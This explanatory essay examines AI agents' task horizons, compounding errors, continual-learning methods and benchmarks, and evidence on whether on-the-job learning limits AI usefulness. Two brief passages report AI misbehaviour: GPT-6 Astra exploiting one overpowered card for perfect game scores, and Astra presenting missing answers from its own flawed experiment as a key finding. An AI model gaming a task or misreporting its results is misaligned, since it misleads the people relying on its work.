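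The model predicts that when users need 80 percent reliability instead of 50 percent, the horizon shrinks to ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32 of its length. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best AI model in Ord's data, the 80 percent horizon was 0.25 of the 50 percent horizon, which he considered close enough given the noise. The table adds METR's estimates for later models. The GPT-5 estimates come from tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*, and the rest from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

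| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.25 |
| GPT-5 | 2.3 hours | 25 minutes | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 0.17 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 0.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 70 minutes | 0.10 |

All the ratios are below a third, and the later ones are well below. With a half-life of 12 hours, Opus 4.6 should have had an 80 percent horizon of almost four hours. Its 50 percent horizon is very uncertain (the 95 percent interval runs from 5 to 61 hours), and both horizons come from the same fitted curve, so the ratio partly reflects METR's choice of curve. But the misses are all in the same direction. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, also found 80 percent horizons only one-sixth to one-quarter as long as the 50 percent ones.

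Agents therefore fail more often on short tasks than a constant failure rate predicts, and less often on long ones. Zhao (2026) reports in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that Ord had concluded by 2026 that the rate probably falls as a task goes on. For example, an agent might make its worst mistakes early, while it is still working out what the task requires.

Another explanation, which Ord had raised in a footnote to his first paper, is that some tasks are harder per minute than others. Suppose an agent's failure rate is constant within each task, but its half-life is 1 hour on half of the tasks and 16 hours on the other half. Across all tasks, its 50 percent horizon is about 3 hours and its 80 percent horizon about 40 minutes, a ratio of 0.22. The hard tasks lower the overall success rate at short lengths, and the easy ones keep it from falling as quickly at long lengths.

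METR's repeated runs show that tasks differ a great deal in how hard they are for GPT-5. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 solved about a third in all six runs, failed another third in all six, and had mixed results on the rest. If every run had been an independent coin toss, all six would have agreed on only about 3 percent of the tasks. So the 50 percent success rate mostly reflects which tasks GPT-5 could do, and much less luck in individual runs.

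Zhao proves that the success curves of most recent models are compatible with a failure rate that falls, stays constant or rises within each task. Repeated runs can narrow down the possibilities only if the first hour of a long task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested a version of that assumption by giving a small open model, Qwen3-8B, chains of simple arithmetic in which each result feeds into the next. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, and in 573 of 800 when the same chain continued to step 48.

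Most of the difference seems to come from the longer lists of numbers in the model's input. In a second model, gpt-oss-20b, longer lists accounted for about half of the difference. Neither experiment involved an agent using tools, so the effect may be larger or smaller in METR's tasks. Still, a model's accuracy per step can depend on the length of the whole task, so a forecaster can't safely measure that accuracy on short tasks and put it into the chain formula.

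### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires no planning or factual knowledge, so the only difficulty is continuing for many steps. They gave each model a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number. At every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

The tested models came from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families and had 4 to 32 billion weights. All but the smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 percent chance of completing 15 turns without an error. With a constant accuracy of 99 percent per turn, that chance would not have fallen below 50 percent until turn 69. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on.

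To find out why, the researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers. With a history of only correct answers, the smaller models still did worse at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone lowered accuracy somewhat. The more wrong answers the history contained, the worse the models did on the next turn. Much larger models were nearly perfect at turn 100 with a correct history, but past errors lowered their accuracy too. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of past errors self-conditioning. They suggest it arises because models are trained to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of errors is likely to contain more.

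Self-conditioning violates Kremer's assumption that mistakes are independent, but it would make no difference in a strict O-ring chain, where the first mistake already ruins the product. It matters for tasks that can still succeed after a mistake or two, because an agent that has just made a mistake is less likely to do the remaining steps well enough to recover.

Asking ordinary models to write out their reasoning before answering did not remove the problem. But Qwen3 models trained to reason by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, did not have it, even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Reasoning first also let models do far more in a single turn. The researchers looked for the largest number of words a model could add up in one go with at least 80 percent success. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120, while the models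 that answered without reasoning first managed six at most. By the chain formula, GPT-5 made one error in about 9,750 steps and Gemini one in about 540. Their accuracies per step, 99.99 and 99.81 percent, would look the same on most tests. (The comparison is rough, because a model can add numbers in groups instead of one at a time.)

### Checking and trying again

As in Kremer's model, checks along the way can greatly change the result. An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time completes a 700-step task about once in 1,100 attempts. If a reliable test runs after every ten steps and the agent redoes any block that fails, it finishes in about 774 steps on average, 11 percent more than a perfect agent.

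In Zhao's experiment, when Qwen3-8B restarted from the correct value at step 24, its error rate on steps 25 to 48 returned to that of a short task. But somebody had to supply that value, and an agent working alone has to check its own results. In software, it can often do this by running the program. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that agents have written a web browser and a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect but better than expected from the agents' measured horizons, probably in part because such programs are easy to test.

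Checking is less useful when the model has to rely on its own judgment. In the running-total task, asking models to verify their answers did not fully eliminate self-conditioning, and taking a majority vote among several attempts only slightly increased the length of task they could complete. Removing earlier answers from the input worked better. A second agent that starts with a clean input might help for the same reason, although two copies of one model could miss the same errors.

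Agents have become better at recovering from mistakes without help. METR's original paper compared failed runs of an early GPT-4 with those of a later model and found that the later one adapted to its mistakes much more often instead of repeating them. People may still be better at this. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. If their failure rate were constant, they would succeed 6 percent of the time on 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded more than 20 percent of the time. Ord suggests that people may correct earlier errors more often, though the data also include people of different ability, which would produce the same pattern.

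### Unreliable or unable

Trying again helps an agent that sometimes succeeds, but not one that cannot do the task at all. GPT-5 had mixed results on a third of the tasks of about two hours. If it succeeds half the time on those, six attempts at each task and a perfect test for choosing among them would raise its overall success rate from 50 percent to 66. If every attempt at every task had an independent 50 percent chance of success, the same six attempts would raise it to 98 percent.

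More capable models can sometimes complete tasks that earlier models never could, but often unreliably. Cotra reports that of METR's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time but only four reliably. Good tests and retries could make it much more reliable on the ten it solved inconsistently. The remaining five might need an ability the model lacked, but a handful of failures can't establish that, because an agent with a 10 percent chance of success on each try will fail six times in a row more than half the time.

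Occasional errors and a missing capability have different effects on when AGI might arrive. If every step already works 99 percent of the time, steady improvement or better checking will lengthen the tasks an agent can do, with no single step holding up the rest. If the agent can't do one step at all, greater accuracy on the others doesn't help. The weak-link argument about AGI concerns this second case, while the long-task data mostly concern the first. Those data look like an O-ring chain only where nobody checks the work and all the tasks are equally hard.

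Some of METR's newer tasks come closer to testing for a missing ability. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). More attempts would not have helped unless the models could tell useful designs from useless ones.

Ordinary work also seems harder for AI than METR's older tasks, which have clear instructions and automatic scoring. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the 80 percent horizons that OpenAI and Google found on their internal work with estimates extrapolated from METR's data. The extrapolated horizons are 33 times longer than OpenAI's and 41 times longer than Google's. The internal figures may include tasks that nobody could have done as described, and they don't separate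 slips from failures caused by something the models lacked.

METR's horizons are least informative about continual learning. METR makes each task self-contained so that it is fair to people and agents who come to it fresh, and compares the human times to those of a new hire or a freelancer. An employee who has spent a year on a project might do the same work much faster. An agent could therefore reach a one-month horizon on such tasks without having to carry over anything it learned from one task to the next.

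## Experiments on continual learning in AI systems

In 2026 several groups tested whether AI agents improve through experience, which METR's self-contained tasks cannot measure. Deployed models normally have fixed weights, so the groups mostly tested workarounds. An agent can keep what it learns in a long input, written notes, stored skills and programs, or the weights themselves. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, observe that researchers now largely treat continual learning as a problem of managing the model's context, which leaves out the weights.

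### Keeping the whole record

The simplest method is to keep everything in the input. An agent working on its tenth question about a database also receives the record of the first nine, including its mistakes and any corrections. Nobody has to decide in advance what will matter later, and no detail is lost as long as the record fits in the input.

The full record of an agent's work stops fitting in the model's input fairly soon. If an agent reads and writes a million tokens in a working day (an invented figure), an input of two million tokens holds two days of work. After three months, or 65 working days, that is about 3 percent of the record.

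Long inputs also take a lot of computation to process. Developers save the model's intermediate calculations on earlier text so that it doesn't have to repeat them. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* (Andrew Lampinen, 2026) describes attempts to compress these saved calculations and to combine those from several documents. This fits more text into the available space, but the space still eventually fills up.

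### Notes and retrieval

When the input is full, the software usually has the model summarize the record and continue from the summary, a step developers call compaction. OpenAI acknowledges that each compaction can lose details such as why a particular fix failed. With GPT-6 Astra, the company gave its coding tool Codex an experimental alternative in which the model keeps notes from one input to the next and can search its earlier messages and test results for anything the notes leave out.

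Notes can outgrow the input too, so many systems fetch only the ones that seem relevant. Typically, the software

1. has a model write short notes after each step or task;
2. turns each note into a list of numbers, such that texts with similar meanings get similar lists;
3. does the same with each new task and finds the notes with the closest numbers;
4. adds those notes to the model's input.

An agent can fail to record a lesson, find it later or apply it correctly. If it succeeds nine times in ten at each stage, it benefits from 73 percent of its lessons. Searching by similarity also works much better when the new job is for the same customer than when the useful lesson comes from a job that looks quite different.

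### Stored skills and code

An agent can also store instructions for a type of task, or a program that does part of it. In one game with guards and moving patrols, GPT-6 Astra first wrote a program to navigate the maze. It then added programs to handle combat and predict the patrols, and used a fourth to compare its predictions with what it saw. A program works the same way every time, and the agent can test it before relying on it.

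Stored skills can interfere with one another. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) had an agent repair code over 12 rounds, with the same families of tasks recurring. When the agent could use every skill on every task, an instruction that helped one family sometimes hurt another. Retrieving only the skills from the task's own family raised average performance from 0.713 to 0.816, with the same skills in storage.

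Cheng and colleagues then ran 27 pairs of task sequences in random order. The agent with separated skills beat the agent with shared skills by 0.063 and beat an agent that never updated its memory by 0.055. The agent with shared skills therefore did slightly worse than the one that never updated its memory.

Adding tools can do similar damage. In Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench*, agents failed tasks they had previously solved after the testers gave them more tools, skills and specialist helper agents to choose from. The largest loss was 34.7 percent, though the model's weights had not changed. New material can therefore spoil old abilities without catastrophic forgetting in the weights. Stronger models may handle stored material better, since *ContinualSkillBench* finds that they benefit more reliably from maintaining skills than weaker models do.

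### Changing the weights

Learning in the weights takes up no room in the input, and it is how models acquire most of their abilities. But the same weights serve many purposes. Suppose a tiny network computes its output as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and both weights are 1, so the input (1, 1) correctly gives 2. The network must then learn that (1, 0) should give 3. Training on that example alone raises w₁ to 3 and leaves w₂ unchanged, because x₂ is zero. The network now gets (1, 0) right, but (1, 1) gives 4 instead of 2.

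The network could represent both facts with w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −1, and training on the two examples together would find those values. Replay applies this idea by mixing old examples into the new training, but it requires keeping those examples, which becomes impractical as tasks accumulate. Other methods allow only very small changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks, or train only a small set of added weights.

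Sparse memory fine-tuning chooses which weights to change based on the new fact. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Jessy Lin and colleagues use a model with a large bank of memory slots, only a few of which are active for any one word. They update only the slots that are much more active for the new fact than for ordinary training text. In the tiny network, this would be like storing the new fact in a third weight that the old fact doesn't use.

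After the model learned a set of new facts this way, its score on older general-knowledge questions fell by 11 percent. The score fell by 89 percent when the researchers retrained all the weights, and by 71 percent when they used a common method that trains only a small set of added weights. The model was much smaller than those in commercial use.

*Nested Learning*, by Ali Behrouz and colleagues at Google (2025), changes the design of the network instead. After release, an ordinary model learns instantly from its input, but its weights stay fixed. In the new design, some parts of the network change after a little text and others only after a lot. The fast parts can pick up something new while the slow ones preserve what the model already knows. The design did better than standard ones of similar size on tests of language and long inputs, but these were also small models, and the tests did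 not involve months of work.

A model can also move its notes into its weights. In context distillation, it answers questions with the notes in its input, then trains to give the same answers without them. Lampinen considers this an effective way to move skills from the input into the weights, but points out that nobody can distill every context.

Some companies already update deployed models from use. In September 2025, the coding company Cursor described training the model behind its code suggestions on users' reactions and releasing new versions several times a day. But every user got the same new weights, so the model learned which suggestions programmers in general accept rather than how a particular firm works.

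### Which problems remain

For decades, researchers on continual learning mostly tried to prevent forgetting. Lampinen thinks this was the wrong problem, because they usually studied small networks, and larger ones forget much less. In a larger network, training on different tasks tends to change different weights. Training on a lot of varied data beforehand also reduces forgetting, and does so more in larger models. Developers already train language models in several very different stages, which wouldn't work if each stage destroyed the results of the one before. Forgetting can also look worse than it is, because networks that fail at an old task often still contain most of what they need for it, and retraining the last layers restores the ability.

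The argument from training stages applies well to large, occasional updates, where developers choose the data and test the result before releasing it. A nightly update from one firm's files would use much less data and receive less checking. The 89 percent drop in Lin's experiment suggests that narrow updates can seriously harm models, at least small ones.

Lampinen also discusses networks that lose the ability to learn new things after much training, and thinks common training techniques can substantially reduce this problem. Lampinen believes language models are still worst at cumulative learning, in which each thing learned makes the next one easier. A mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts learns another one faster, and may understand the earlier ones better after learning it. Language models have trained on an enormous number of tasks, but they can't necessarily learn an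 entirely new field as efficiently as that experience would suggest.

He sees two possible solutions. A combination of notes, retrieval and distillation may be enough, in which case the main obstacles are cost and technical difficulty. Or models may need something more fundamental that has no sharp boundary between learning in the input and learning in the weights. Nested learning is an attempt at the second solution. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that learning in the weights may be closer than people commonly assume, if recent techniques also work at larger scale.

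Lampinen adds that continual learning is "not obviously a necessary feature" for any particular goal. Language models seem to have produced new mathematical insights without it, even if a human mathematician would learn a new area more efficiently. This goes against the weak-link argument, at least for single discoveries. The argument may still hold for jobs that depend on years of work with the same clients.

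### Continual Learning Bench

A model can do well on a sequence of tasks simply because it was good at them to begin with. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, therefore run each system twice, once with its earlier experience and once with a fresh start on every problem. They measure

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

If an agent averages 40 points out of 100 from a fresh start and 55 with experience, it has gained 15 of a possible 60 points, or 25 percent.

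The benchmark has six kinds of task, each with a hidden pattern that a system can't know from its training. In one, the agent answers 40 questions about a database of product reviews, and it scores higher the fewer exploratory queries it needs. The tables have obscure names, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. An agent that works this out early can answer later questions much faster. Halfway through, the designers rename tables and change formats, so part of what the agent learned is now wrong. Two or three outside experts reviewed each task for realism.

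Asawa and colleagues tested twelve combinations of models and memory methods. The table shows the gains, in percent, for three of the five models, with 95 percent margins of error where they reported them.

| Method | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole record in the input | 25.4 ± 3.6 | 20.1 ± 9.1 | 6.2 ± 3.8 |
| Notes the model keeps itself | 18.2 ± 3.4 | 7.8 ± 3.0 | 9.4 ± 3.0 |
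| Automatic notes and retrieval (Mem0) | – | 20.2 ± 5.9 | – |
| A growing playbook of lessons (ACE) | – | 8.6 ± 2.5 | – |
| Coding agent with compaction | 23.9 ± 5.7 | 14.6 | – |

Even the best system achieved only about a quarter of the maximum gain. That maximum may be out of reach, since for many of the tasks nobody knows how well the best possible learner would do.

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the whole record works better than dedicated memory systems. This was true of most of the systems they tried, but Mem0 matched the whole record when both used GPT-5.4, and with Gemini the model's own notes scored slightly higher, though within the margins of error. ACE did much worse and cost the most, at about $63 for a full run, compared with $18 for the whole record with the same model.

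The top system learned fairly well to forecast sales and to map radio channels, which required remembering transmitters that had gone silent. It learned almost nothing at poker, in an unfamiliar codebase or from a series of disease studies. In the disease studies, every system seemed to follow misleading correlations. Agents also tended to hold on to early beliefs that feedback had shown to be wrong.

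With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model's own notes carried over best when the environment changed, but agents with the whole record adapted faster to the current environment. The ACE method carried over almost nothing after a change.

Asawa and colleagues tested no method that changes a model's weights, and their sequences contain only tens of problems. Both limits matter for the argument about AGI. The models they tested also date from early 2026 or before.

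Two other benchmarks extend the approach. According to *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026), AgentCL, by Yiheng Shu and colleagues, uses controlled sequences of coding, research and language reasoning tasks to test whether agents can remember earlier work and combine it in later tasks. In that paper's own benchmark, each task is a small machine-learning project in which the agent forms hypotheses, runs code and picks a final solution. The researchers measure how earlier projects affect where the agent starts, what it tries and how well it does.

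### Practice at a board game

AI systems' ability to improve through practice has changed quickly. In July 2026, *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice*, from the research group Epoch AI, reported on agents that played Earthborne Rangers, an obscure and complicated card-based game, 10 or 30 times in a row. Epoch AI told the agents to take notes, learn from their mistakes and aim for the best score in the last fifth of the playthroughs. A person needs two to four hours per playthrough, so 30 playthroughs correspond to 60 to 120 hours of human practice.

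Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not improve. An expert player could reach 20 of 21 objectives, and the models stayed far below that throughout. They tried few of the possible card decks, although they could have used most of their playthroughs to experiment. They also kept taking avoidable damage. An expert takes so little damage that a day in the game lasts about 15 rounds, while days lasted fewer than 8 rounds for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8.

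Epoch then gave the models a strategy guide with all the advice an experienced player could think of, which added only 2 to 3.5 objectives. A later guide with more specific instructions helped more, so the small gain was at least partly due to the quality of the first guide, and not just to the models failing to act on good advice.

In October, Epoch AI reported that GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score in over half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, which Epoch then banned. More recently, Epoch's Benjamin Ou reported in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Claude Fable 5.2 and two versions of Gemini 4 were the first models to improve substantially over 10 playthroughs.

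The July result therefore didn't reveal a fixed limit on what a model can learn from notes. Some of the improvement may be specific to games, since Epoch had expected focused training on similar games to help. Even so, within a few months models went from no measurable learning to substantial learning on a task that takes people 20 to 40 hours.

### ARC-AGI-3

Newer models learn very well within a single short game. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar games without instructions, in which the player has to find out the rules and the goal by trying things. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the same model in two setups. (ARC Prize is the foundation that runs the test.)

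The standard setup is the same for every company's models: the model writes its own notes, and only those notes carry forward. The second setup uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and to compact the conversation when it gets long. The table gives percentage scores at each level of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts.

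| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Very high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

The widely quoted scores of 62.7 and 99.9 percent come from different effort levels. The difference between the two setups is 36 points at maximum effort and 80 points at low effort. Extra reasoning usually helps in the standard setup but makes almost no difference in the other, probably because the model in the standard setup has to work out again from its notes what it had already understood. On games the model solved in both setups, it used about twice as many tokens in the standard one.

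The weights and the games are the same in both setups, so the difference in scores must come from what the software keeps and how. But the setups differ in how they handle both the hidden reasoning and the conversation. With effort set to none, in the bottom row of the table, there should be little hidden reasoning to preserve, yet the score still rises from 35 to 97 percent. Most of the benefit may therefore come from keeping a fuller record of the game. OpenAI may also have trained the model to work with these features, in which case the standard setup lowers the score for reasons other than memory.

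Other changes to the software can matter just as much. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test it against everything they had seen so far, and plan with it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13 to 95 percent with the same weights. Some of this gain came from rerunning the games that went badly, at higher effort, and keeping the better score. Better memory is only part of the change to the software, since the model also had to check its ideas.

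With OpenAI's features, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels. But people spent only about ten minutes on each game they attempted. A new employee's first three months contain about 520 working hours, some 3,000 times as long. The games also have fixed rules and a definite goal, while a job may give no clear feedback for weeks, and a client's wishes can change. An agent that remembers one game in full hasn't had to decide which information will still matter months later.

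### A substitute or a delay

For tasks that would take a person up to about a week, notes and long inputs now seem to be a good substitute for learning in the weights, provided that the lessons can be put into words. The newer results on Earthborne Rangers and ARC-AGI-3 are difficult to explain otherwise. GPT-5's score of zero for memory storage made continual learning look completely missing, but it now looks more like a capability that half works. The important question is therefore how much other abilities can make up for what is still missing.

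The remaining gaps are mostly of three kinds. Models do badly when the lesson is a faint pattern spread over many noisy cases, as in the disease studies. They have trouble giving up outdated beliefs. They may also lack skills that are hard to describe, such as a sense of when to take a risk. An agent can have notes on its practice and still be no more skillful, the opposite of H.M., who acquired such skills through practice he couldn't remember. *Prosaic Continual Learning* draws a related distinction between the right information, which notes give a model, and real gains in intelligence, which have to wait for the next generation of models.

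These gaps will probably grow the longer an agent is on the job, because an input of fixed size has to represent more and more experience. In the earlier example, the agent needs no summary for the first two days, but after three months it has to leave out 97 percent of the record, and it has to choose what to omit before knowing what it will need. The gaps could still grow slowly, because most of what happens in an office on an ordinary day never matters again, and an agent that can search the full record doesn't have to get every choice right. None of these benchmarks runs long enough to measure how fast the gaps grow.

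A decisive experiment would give copies of one model the same three months of real work, with equal computing budgets, and compare

- a copy that starts every task fresh;
- a copy with notes, search and stored programs;
- a copy with notes written by an experienced human colleague;
- a copy that updates its weights every night but keeps no notes;
- a copy with both its own notes and weight updates.

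The researchers would test all five on new tasks after one week, one month and three months, along with a group of newly hired people. They would also change some of the firm's procedures halfway through and retest old abilities to check for forgetting. If the copy with both methods pulled further ahead of the copy with notes alone as the months passed, notes would only be delaying the need for weight updates, but if the lead stayed small, notes could substitute for them. A large advantage for the colleague's notes would mean that the model was weak at writing notes, which better training before release might fix without later weight updates.

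But firms would rarely keep the same model for three months, because better ones appear several times a year. So the experiment needs a sixth copy, with a newer model taking over the old one's notes halfway through. If that copy did as well as those with nightly updates, developers might only need to change the weights a few times a year, as they already do.

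## What incomplete AI systems already do, and what forecasters infer

Nobody has shown that an AI model can learn from months of work the way an employee does, so what models can already do is a rough test of the weak-link argument. If every kind of thinking needed every mental ability, models without this continual learning would achieve little at any task. If only some work needs continual learning, models should fail mainly at jobs that depend on experience and do well at others.

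### Mathematics without on-the-job learning

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it also published two new results about prime numbers. Mathematicians had known for more than a decade that infinitely many pairs of primes lie at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann recently lowered that number to 240, and Astra helped lower it to 186. The other result concerns unusually long stretches without primes. Astra improved part of a bound on their length that had not changed in more than 80 years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has solved two open problems in theoretical physics.

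These results rule out the strictest weak-link view, on which a mind without continual learning can't do anything difficult. They don't rule out a narrower version, because mathematics may not need the missing ability. Most of what a proof builds on is in published papers and textbooks, which the model learned from in training, and a proof's correctness doesn't depend on a particular client's preferences. Similarly, H.M. did well on IQ tests because they relied little on the ability he had lost.

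Astra scores 97.6 percent on research-level mathematics but far lower on other work. OpenAI lists 41.4 percent on AutomationBench, a test of professional work, and 40.9 percent on its own data science tasks. Some of the difference may be because some tests are harder than others.

Different models also have different weak points. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* compares models on an index that combines many benchmarks. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics, but in software engineering it scored 164, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. A firm can use Astra for mathematics and Fable for programming, but combining models doesn't help with an ability that every model lacks.

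### Research speed at Anthropic

AI research is a harder test than a proof, because it is a whole job with many different tasks. From August to October 2026, a small team from METR studied whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on the company's benchmark index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

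METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. On the simplest reading, AI adds 0.7 times the earlier pace and other causes add 0.2 times, so without help from AI, Anthropic's researchers would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before.

These figures are uncertain. Other ways of analyzing the benchmarks give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and also reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

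Anthropic's code output, which had risen about eightfold by the second quarter of 2026, is another clue to how strictly the steps of research depend on one another. In a July 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa worked out what the increase might imply for a researcher's total output.

Suppose a researcher used to spend half her time coding, and her output is the minimum of her code and her other work. Even if coding became instantaneous, she could only double her other work, by spending all her time on it. She would then need only twice as much code, so writing eight times as much wouldn't raise her output further. If the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 1 instead of 0 and she can code eight times as fast, she still spends half her time on code, and her output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

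Values of σ between 0 and 1 give similar gains in output, of about 2.7 at σ = 0.5 and 2.6 at σ = 0.3. But coding would have to be about 23 times as fast at σ = 0.5, and over 100 times as fast at σ = 0.3, to explain an eightfold increase in code. So either the steps of research are easier to substitute for one another than the tasks in Jones and Tonetti's model of the economy, or much of the extra code is worth less than the old code. Kwa's calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, and others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusions.

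Anthropic's researchers also do whatever the AI can't, like the worker in Gans and Goldfarb's economic model. The acceleration is therefore good evidence that an incomplete AI can be very useful alongside people, but much weaker evidence of what it could do alone.

### Work that fell short

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave six leading models five kinds of task from Epoch AI's own work, including graphic design and planning research projects. They graded the results by the standards they apply to employees. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the criteria on average. Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision if a person had submitted it.

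A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models, including newer versions of both. None met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two are about equal on Epoch's benchmark index.

A model can score 82 percent on average and still produce almost no acceptable work. Suppose a report has to meet ten criteria, and a model meets each one independently with the same probability. If that probability is 65 percent, the model meets all ten in about one of every 74 attempts. At 82 percent it does so in about one of every 7, and at 95 percent in about three of every 5. Epoch could therefore go from automating almost nothing to automating a lot while the average score rises fairly steadily.

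The finding that no model passed any task also partly reflects which tasks Epoch included. Epoch had already removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that work. If it keeps removing tasks that AI can do, the remaining tasks will always be ones that AI fails.

AI agents' success rate on freelance work is also low but rising. The Remote Labor Index gives agents real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human judges decide whether a paying client would accept the results. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects when the index came out. Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8 percent, about twice the rate of Claude Opus 4.8.

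### Which failures continual learning might explain

Many of these failures have little to do with learning on the job. In one of Epoch's tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and gave them too few tokens, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. A competent researcher would probably have caught this on their first day at Epoch, so poor judgment is a likelier cause than an inability to learn on the job.

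The graphic design task is a better candidate. Hong and colleagues gave Fable 5.1 many examples of Epoch's style, and it produced a graph with far too much information. A human designer can learn a house style from months of corrections, and a model that learned the same way might improve. But Fable 5.1 already had the examples, and its graph was too cluttered by almost any standard, so weak visual judgment probably explains much of the failure.

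In November, Hong found that models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. Models may have to overcome this last weakness before they get better at continual learning, because a worker who can't tell good work from bad will learn little from practice unless someone else points out the mistakes.

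AI systems' lack of experience with a client explains even less of their failure on freelance projects. Clients often hire freelancers they have never worked with, so the projects can't depend much on months of shared history. Many of the projects do require good vision or skill with design software. Even a human freelancer who is new to the client brings years of practice in the trade, which a model can only get from training.

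Epoch and the Remote Labor Index only compare finished pieces of work, though, so neither test would detect the problem that matters most to Patel. An employee may be no better than a model on the first assignment but far better on the hundredth.

### The case for continual learning as the main obstacle

Patel argues that people are useful at work mainly because they learn on the job. In his June 2025 post for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he says he spent probably more than 100 hours building small tools with language models to help produce the show. The tools rewrote transcripts and picked out clips at about a 5 out of 10, and didn't get better over time. His human editors became extremely good by noticing small things and thinking about what his audience liked.

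Patel compares a model that relies on notes to a saxophone student whose teacher sends her away after her first mistake. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student has to play from those instructions. However good the instructions become, none of the students will learn to play. Patel therefore expected that if AI progress had stopped in June 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar jobs would have disappeared. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does.

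Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, notes that AI companies pay for large numbers of practice environments that teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. He reasons that most of this spending would be pointless if AI models were about to learn such skills on the job. He concedes that it makes sense to teach common tools once and share the skill with every copy of a model, but thinks most jobs also require many skills specific to one company.

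For example, a biologist told Patel that her work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that training a model for that would be easy. Patel thinks this misses the point, because another laboratory prepares its slides differently and every job contains many such small tasks. Training a separate model for each would cost more than it was worth. He also rejects the idea that firms are just slow to adopt new technology. Firms hire people all the time, he argues, and an AI that could learn like a person would be easier to bring in than a new employee.

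Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to the June post that most useful tasks are limited by something else. In software engineering at the time, AI couldn't match a person given three hours, usually because it got confused or was bad at working independently. Greenblatt also thinks that AI and human learning differ in degree. AI systems are worse than people at judging their own work and learn less from each example, but they are improving at both.

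The evidence since then partly supports Greenblatt. The failures Epoch reported were mostly failures of judgment, and the newest models improve at a board game by taking notes, which is more than the saxophone comparison would suggest. But ten games provide much less experience than a year in a job, so Patel's main claim has not been properly tested.

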